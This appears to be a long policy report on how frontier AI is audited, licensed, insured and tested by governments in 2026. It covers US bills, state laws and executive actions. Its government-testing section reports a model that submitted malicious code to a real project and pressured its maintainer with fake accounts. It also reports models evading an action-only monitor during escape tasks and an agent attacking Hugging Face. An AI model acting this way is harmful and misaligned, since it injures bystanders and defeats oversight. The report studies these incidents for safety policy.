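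Competition could also lower standards, because many companies would prefer a lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge private regulators by results and write rules to protect their integrity. Suppose the government allows banks to approve 5 fraudulent payments in every 100,000, or 500 in 10 million. If one regulator's client banks average 300 per 10 million and another's average 900, the government knows to question the second regulator's licence.

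This safeguard depends on harms that happen often enough to be counted, as they do in banking, hiring and driving, where most of the paper's examples come from. If the outcome were "no catastrophe", a strict regulator and a careless one might both have perfect records for years. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case.

### Certification in return for a liability shield

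In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty bank accounts, the victims could still sue the criminal but generally not the company.

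The private bodies would examine whole companies, because developers change their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, since nobody yet knows which approach is best.

The liability shield attracts developers only if they expect lawsuits to be expensive. A company that expects misuse claims to cost it $50 million a year will pay $20 million for certification. One that expects to lose only $5 million will stay out, and the private body will have no power over it. But when expected claims are large, victims also lose the most from the shield, and the certifier has to replace the pressure that lawsuits would have put on the company.

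A developer could also look for the easiest certificate, because meeting one licensed body's standard would be enough to earn the liability shield, according to the forum post *Liability for Misuse of Models*. Ball's answer is for the government to review certifiers periodically, with the power to revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. A developer that behaved recklessly would also lose its protection. These measures would deter blatant leniency, but officials would need their own evidence to notice a certifier whose tests were merely too easy.

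### Fathom's IVOs

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned these ideas into model legislation. Under its model, government sets the safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify that companies meet them, and companies opt in. A speaker from Fathom, quoted in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, said that verification should create a rebuttable presumption that a company had met a heightened standard of care. A court would start from that assumption, but an injured person could still try to disprove it. This would give companies weaker protection than Ball's shield.

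Fathom has since moved away from a purely voluntary scheme. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says participation should be compulsory where the possible harm is catastrophic, such as a biological attack or the loss of human control over a model. Verification would stay voluntary for lesser harms to people and property, with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance as incentives.

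To guard against leniency, Fathom would make the developer, the verifier and the body that sets the standard independent of one another, and would have verifiers test the models with their own methods instead of checking a company's paperwork. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary checks better than the compulsory ones, which matters because competition is most dangerous where a lenient verdict could do the most harm.

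### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft federal law that named IVOs. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

The bill imposes more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish safety information when they release a new model. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check that they follow it. Only "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion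 and earned more than $5 billion over the same period, need an IVO.

The IVO has a harder job than the annual auditor because it has to judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards are good enough. It can demand unredacted records at any time. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary finds that the danger remains. A developer that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

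An IVO therefore cannot itself stop a model. This division makes sense because a private firm with one large client would find it hard to shut down that client's main product, and the Secretary has to defend an order in court.

The standard IVOs apply is less satisfactory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats risk as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $100 billion in yearly benefits and sees a 2% yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected yearly loss is $20 billion, so on a simple comparison the model passes. If the expected benefits were only $10 billion, the same model with the same safeguards would fail.

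The bill does not prescribe this calculation, but any version of the test requires someone to estimate the benefits and decide how much danger they justify. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such choices. Under the bill, a private verifier proposes benchmarks and methods in its licence application, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, approves them. An Under Secretary with enough expert staff could reject a weak method, but outsiders might never learn how the verifier had weighed benefits to one group against danger to another.

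### How an IVO could lose its licence

To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of income. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if its methods become obsolete, or if the IVO loses its independence or neglects its duties.

The strongest ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that a model it verified falls short of the required level of safety. The IVO has a defence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This defence gives verifiers a reason to put awkward findings in writing, which several of Boeing's delegates lacked.

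The threat is still weaker than it looks. If an IVO approves a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the model has about a 90% chance of causing none in ten years. The Under Secretary can act before an accident, but would need test results from someone else to show that the IVO was wrong. A second team could supply those results by repeating a sample of the IVO's tests, as the colleges did for Gujarat's factory auditors.

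Lawsuits would add little pressure. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), IVOs would be immune from most claims over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade more organisations to enter a risky business. It would also protect a certifier as careless as TÜV Rheinland was with PIP's breast implants, as long as the carelessness was not deliberate.

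Very few companies would meet the spending threshold for a "very large" developer, so IVOs would have few customers. A body whose income comes from those customers seems unlikely to be fully independent of the industry. This may be why the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent.

The government would also need expertise. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and licences. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage that promotes AI auditing, praised the auditing provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases but asked for further improvements.

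### The December revision

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary named the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind this clause targeted. Purser welcomed the clause as narrower than the June draft's. However, the clause could still have replaced audits that state law already required with federal audits that nobody had yet organised.

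Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws. The revision keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers' own benchmarks would probably matter more. Obernolte had not joined the new bill, although Trahan said they were still talking. Of two rival bills, MONITOR also relies on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators.

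The White House was moving faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The short deadline favoured organisations that already worked with the companies, since no federal licensing system existed to approve new ones.

### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* adds that the audits are annual and the law sets rules for what auditors can see and how long records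 must be kept.

A compliance auditor has a clearer question to answer than an IVO does under the FRONTIER Act, because the auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding how dangerous a model may be. Compliance audits share the weakness of the Jensen Farms audit, in which the auditor applied a checklist that was too lenient. A company with a vague safety framework could easily pass an Illinois audit.

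Connecticut's SB 5 comes closest to Fathom's original voluntary model. It passed the state Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17 (The Framework, 2026). The law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The state sets the safety outcomes, and companies choose whether to take part. Certification helps a company in court but does not fully shield it. The pilot could show whether companies want such certificates, but the volunteers may well be the most careful companies, as the owners of inspected boilers were in Victorian Britain.

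Virginia's HB 797 requires a commission of legislators to study independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend a licensing law, which the state could consider in early 2027. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill as enacted alongside a companion, SB 384, but neither bill creates a verifier.

### What became of SB 813 in California

The California legislature's record, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), shows that the governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the legal research organisation LawAI, says that the bill failed, but this is true only of its liability shield, which legislators had removed.

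According to the earlier digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would at first have licensed private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The next major version dropped the presumption and gave the licensing to a new state commission. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the commission was still in the bill on 1 July, after the Senate had passed it by 31 votes to 7. Later amendments removed the commission.

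The final law makes California's existing Government Operations Agency responsible for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO can lose its designation for reasons including misleading the agency, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates. The fee cannot depend on the verdict, though the developer can still reward a lenient IVO with another contract.

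The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* implies that it does. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives the developer a modest benefit and leaves victims in nearly the same position as before.

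A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Together the two laws regulate auditors much more than the companies they audit. The laws may still be useful if later laws require audits, because a state cannot easily require companies to hire qualified auditors when it has no way to tell who is qualified.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that considered SB 813, proposed a much stronger law on 7 December 2026. Under her ASSURE Act (AB 1), the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether SB 53 obliged companies to report the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The new bill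 would require companies to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. It would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Whom someone must check | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Superseded by Trahan's revision | Large developers by an auditor, very large ones also by an IVO | The developer |
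| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Law, with a voluntary pilot | Nobody | The company, from up to five approved IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, but only orders a study | Nobody | Not yet decided |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with IVO criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | The company, from designated or registered bodies |
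| California ASSURE Act | Introduced on 7 December | Developers spending above $100 million a year | The state |

Only the ASSURE Act takes the choice of checker away from the developer, as the Gujarat reform did.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal rules in June 2026. OpenAI's came out on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* followed about a week later with an essay by Dario Amodei.

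In their proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI agree that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". OpenAI wanted policymakers to have continuing access to information about companies' most capable internal systems, their security, and their progress towards AI that improves itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over how much power government should have. As Fathom reads their plans, Anthropic would let government block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI would give government only an advisory role. Anthropic would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, set the safety outcomes, whereas OpenAI would have it set only the auditing method and let developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic's plan includes licensing,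 pooled funding for evaluators and measures to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

Fathom has promoted licensed verifiers for two years, so it unsurprisingly ranks OpenAI's proposal last. There is a case for starting with methods, because outcome standards are of little use if assessors cannot measure the outcomes. In May, OpenAI had published advice on a common source of error. Evaluators may underestimate what a model can do if they test it without the tools, memory and computing budget that its performance depends on. But even with a common method, someone must decide which results are unacceptable, and under OpenAI's plan that would still mostly be the company.

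Pooled funding is the most useful detail in either proposal. If all developers pay into a fund that pays the evaluators, a company cannot punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract. Anthropic's existing policy gives reviewers less independence, since the company picks them itself with the approval of its trust.

### AI Assurance Levels

A licence shows who may carry out an audit, but readers of its results also need to know how thorough the audit was. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. Higher levels require more access to non-public information and justify more confidence in the conclusions.

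At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. Such an audit can catch mistakes and careless claims, but a company could probably mislead the auditors if it wanted to. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, so they can check more of the company's statements and examine how it manages risk as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checking. At level 4, auditors should be able to rule out serious deception by the company.

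Frontier companies reach level 1 at best. Brundage and colleagues see level 2 as a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An Illinois compliance audit could be level 1 or 2, depending on the records the auditor sees. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be better placed to reach a higher level because it would have a right to unredacted material at any time.

When outside evaluators get deep access to a model, the company fears that they will leak its secrets, and the evaluators fear that the company will learn the test questions and train its models to pass. To address the evaluators' concern, a pilot described by MINT Research let an outside evaluator test a Google model without Google seeing the prompts. Google's researchers thought this guarantee would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

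### Insurance as an alternative

An AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would choose and pay the bodies that judge them, and compares this to letting players hire their own referees. For example, Stan reported that METR, an outside evaluator, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the company's agents. The credits do not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an evaluator that relies on such help is less free to offend the company that provides it.

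The essay would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer bears the loss when it underestimates a danger, so it has reason to inspect carefully, demand safeguards and charge reckless companies more. Developers could still choose their insurer, but an insurer that won business by ignoring risks would expect to lose money on it.

Insurers sometimes have a stronger reason to prevent harm than their customers do. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. Suppose fireproofing costs $5,000 and reduces the owner's expected losses by $3,000 and the neighbours' by $4,000. The owner will not pay for it, but a company that insures the whole street saves $7,000 and can afford to subsidise the work. An insurer that covered most AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

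Relying on insurers to inspect AI developers works only if the insurer must pay for most of the damage, as British boiler insurance showed. A liability shield like the one Ball proposed would weaken the incentive to inspect, because the insurer would no longer pay for most misuse. A legislature that wants insurers to police AI developers therefore has to keep developers liable.

Insurers also need to know what they are covering. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the current shortage of coverage mainly to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how they manage them, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers were better at pricing the risk than reducing it. The paper is about businesses that use AI, but a developer's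 insurer would face similar problems.

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) could help here, because an insurer could make an IVO's report a condition of coverage. If the insurer chose and paid the IVO, the insurer would have no reason to want a flattering report. American fire insurers once had a similar arrangement with Underwriters' Laboratories.

### Losses too large to insure

The worst AI accidents may be impossible to insure in the ordinary way. Suppose a disaster that would cost $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A premium of $500 million a year would cover the expected loss, but the insurer would need a thousand years of premiums to pay for one disaster, which could happen in the first year. A car insurer with a million customers can predict its yearly claims quite well, whereas an AI insurer would have a few customers and might receive one ruinous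 claim.

Bankruptcy also limits how much an insurer has to lose. An insurer with $20 billion of capital would lose all of it whether a disaster cost $50 billion or $500 billion, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger one. A mandate could require more capital and stop developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, but no insurer could hold enough for every possible catastrophe.

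AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for natural disasters and cyberattacks. Investors receive high interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. This spreads a large loss among hedge funds and other institutions that are willing to bear it. The bond must define the disaster clearly, which is easier to do for a hurricane than for a model that escapes its developer's control. Investors would also need reliable safety evidence to price the bond.

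Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme for these losses. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join, and each would pay a fee based on its risk. The government would promise to cover disasters and could use the fees to reward safer practices without an insurer in between. Officials would face the same measurement problem as private insurers, along with pressure from companies that wanted lower fees.

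Trout acknowledges that the financial argument for the scheme does not apply to existential risks, because no government could pay compensation after such a disaster. Protection against those risks depends on someone having the evidence and the legal power to stop a model before it does harm.

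## Government testing and inspection of frontier AI

The British and US governments each have a body that tests frontier models: UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI. Both depend on developers for access, and neither can stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, although the models had not crossed any published limit. Several bills now in Congress would connect the testing to the power to stop a model.

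### Testing by invitation

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The institute wants to keep this voluntary system. It endorses a plan suggested by Dean Ball, who devised the liability shield for certified developers, and Kevin Frazier. Developers would share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before launch, and the government would respond to threats through existing channels. The plan would need no new law. The institute fears that a later administration would use any formal power to block models as a political weapon.

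But voluntary testing leaves choices to the developer, such as whether a model is new enough to share and what to do if the results are bad. CAISI's position is also insecure because, without a law establishing it, a future Commerce Secretary could presumably reorganise or close it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would write CAISI into statute, with a director who oversees evaluations of American and foreign systems.

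UK AISI can get deeper access to models than any customer has. In a July 2026 test, it used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards switched off. It also publishes research that companies and other governments can use. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When UK AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that checked only their actions. UK AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so inspectors may be losing one of their best sources of evidence.

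### A government test that attacked a real project

During the July test, Mythos 5 had internet access. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment of the incident.

UK AISI replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Testers therefore cannot rely on a warning in the instructions to protect bystanders. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so recognising the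 test may explain some of the improvement.

Companies' tests had caused similar incidents that summer, so the danger applies to private as well as government testing. It comes from the conditions that make a test informative. Evaluators may underestimate what a model can do if they keep its safeguards on and its internet access off. If they remove the safeguards and allow internet access, they need other barriers around the test. A closed copy of the software project, with simulated maintainers, would be safer, although a model might behave differently if it noticed the simulation.

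A public tester also needs an independent body to investigate its accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA, so it could blame the agency as well as Boeing for the door plug that blew out in 2024. UK AISI investigated its own test and, to its credit, published embarrassing findings, but an independent investigator would be more convincing the next time a test harms someone.

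### The June order

American policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had a new level of hacking ability. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs government agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

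The order then offers developers a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The public may get the model later than the partners do. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could start work on 1 September.

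The order's threshold covers only hacking, although AI companies' safety frameworks also set thresholds for biological weapons and other dangers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", which helps explain why an intelligence agency sets the threshold. The Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work, has only a consultative role in this part of the order, and the NSA director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

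The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) praises the order for creating the structure of a workable system but criticises it for not making the system compulsory.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes his letter as directing Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals.

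Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to cut off everyone, including Americans. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in the legal publication Lawfare that the government had enormous power to treat frontier AI as a national security asset but no coherent rules on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The letter's wording would also have covered British testers at UK AISI.

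The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, objected that the decision was made without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. It added that because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt the company. Access to both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

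### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next model faced similar treatment before launch. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The journalist Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as an answer to whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

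According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and explained it to companies in meetings, but decided not to publish it. Only participating companies could see the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Smaller developers, researchers and allied governments had to rely on leaks.

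One leak, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), described sensible precautions for the review. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible. If they disagreed about a model, outsiders would not know whose view had prevailed.

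The framework also leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The review is voluntary, and a Chinese company has little reason to hand its next model to the NSA. A government also cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

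In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. More is public about a separate agreement between the White House's AI task force and leading developers. It is also non-binding, but in December the two sides set deadlines for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX set a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors and January dates for control standards and for reviews by company boards.

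### Is this a licensing system?

*License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the order officially disclaims licensing and that the administration stresses that participation is voluntary. An essay in Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. It predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to create one.

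Adam Conner, of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, disagrees about the practical effect, which he calls de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare. He makes the full argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), writing that the administration now determines what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it to the public. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. After Anthropic lost its two newest models, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing a request would have serious consequences.

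Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in late June that events had confirmed its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice.

The administration is right that no company legally needs a licence. Conner describes more accurately how a company must behave, although his case rests mainly on two episodes within a month. The courts offer less protection than the Just Security essay suggests, because they can rule only if someone sues. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch widely, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer and annoyed the officials making the decision.

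### Power without a published threshold

Steamboat owners could work out from the 1852 act what pressure an inspector would allow. When the US government used its power to stop AI models in June 2026, it had not published a comparable limit, which made it harder for developers to prepare and for others to judge the decision.

Suppose officials give two models the same 20 hacking tasks. One completes 12 and goes on sale, while the other completes 9 and has to wait. If the published limit is 10, the second developer can show that officials made a mistake. Without a published limit, it cannot tell whether they found something worse in another test, changed the limit or favoured its rival. Conner worries about this kind of favouritism, and imagines a president who holds back one company's model but clears one from a competitor his family has invested in, or who makes only one political party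 a trusted partner before an election.

He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But even a justified decision looks arbitrary if nobody can compare it with a rule, and the return of Anthropic's models was as hard to assess as their removal.

Unpredictability also hurts businesses, because a company can plan for a strict rule more easily than for an unknown one. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost it without warning. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump regulating lightly, now missed the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured.

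There is a good argument for keeping the NSA's hacking tasks secret. If the agency published them, developers could train their models on the answers, and hostile states would learn which abilities worried it most. This argument applies only to the tasks, so the government could still publish a description of the ability that makes a model too dangerous, name the official who decides, set a time limit and explain how a company can appeal. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

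The framework also leaves basic questions unanswered. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, made this point in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* the day after the August meetings. Two months later, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access.

### Approval before release, or evaluators inside the company

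Two proposals from late 2026 would give the government's power a statutory basis. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards set by the government.

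| | White House framework | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Officials from several agencies | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before release | Before internal use or release |
| Power to stop a model | None in the order, though Commerce has used export controls | The government can refuse approval | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

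Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market until the government approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Under SAFE, the government appears to have to step in to block a model, so delay is more likely to favour the developer. The choice between them depends partly on whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, losing a few months of sales seems less harmful than releasing it too early.

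SAFE has an advantage in timing because evaluators inside the company could see a model before any decision about release. An approval rule alone would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agent, which attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. Like the FAA with Boeing, the evaluators would still need enough knowledge of their own to question the company's descriptions.

Under the draft, CAISI could also require companies to set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. At present, Anthropic decides for itself how much faster AI progress must become before its strictest review applies. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers.

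The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. That is about eight times as long as the 69 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 and its release of GPT-6 Astra.

Both proposals would satisfy part of what Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked for in a September letter to the Senate. The groups called for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The White House has refused to publish its own framework, which suggests that a new law should also require transparency from the government.

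### Using consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used its existing powers to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported that it asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

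Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to answer its questions. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised a safeguard that it knew did not work, the FTC would have a familiar kind of case. A case would be harder to bring against a company that honestly disclosed a serious danger and released the model anyway, because the agency would have to show that the release was unfair rather than deceptive. The FTC also usually acts after the conduct has occurred.

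The investigation may still change what companies do. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If it does, the FTC would influence safety standards through individual cases, without having set a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

### Which checks should the state do itself?

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, which cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity.

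From these cases Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing who should develop an audit's method, collect the evidence and judge it:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, judging by the uncertainty of the risks, the possible harm to outsiders, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. A critical audit needs an auditor that the developer does not choose.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. If there are many audits and they require no secrets, private firms can do them more cheaply.
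3. Choose the type of auditor that fits: a public body, an expert whom the state appoints, a firm that the developer hires or the developer's own staff.

Under these steps, public bodies would run the most sensitive tests of AI models, and private auditors would do most checks on governance and security. The sensitive tests can reveal how to misuse a model and have no standard method. State-appointed experts could share this work, like the auditors assigned to factories in the Gujarat experiment. Private auditors could also run simple benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions, through a model's ordinary interface. Stein and colleagues think developers would help collect evidence in every case.

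The first step relies partly on judgment. Stein and colleagues rated each field as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors, including the four that make an audit critical, and averaged the scores. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. That range runs from slightly below the score for power grid cybersecurity to above the score for nuclear plant cybersecurity. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore accept the method and still prefer private auditors.

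One factor is market concentration, which economists measure by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Stein and colleagues assumed two AI developers with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power. Direct public testing is more practical when officials have only a few developers to examine.

### How many inspectors?

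Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They counted the auditors in other fields and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, its size in 2024:

| Field | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
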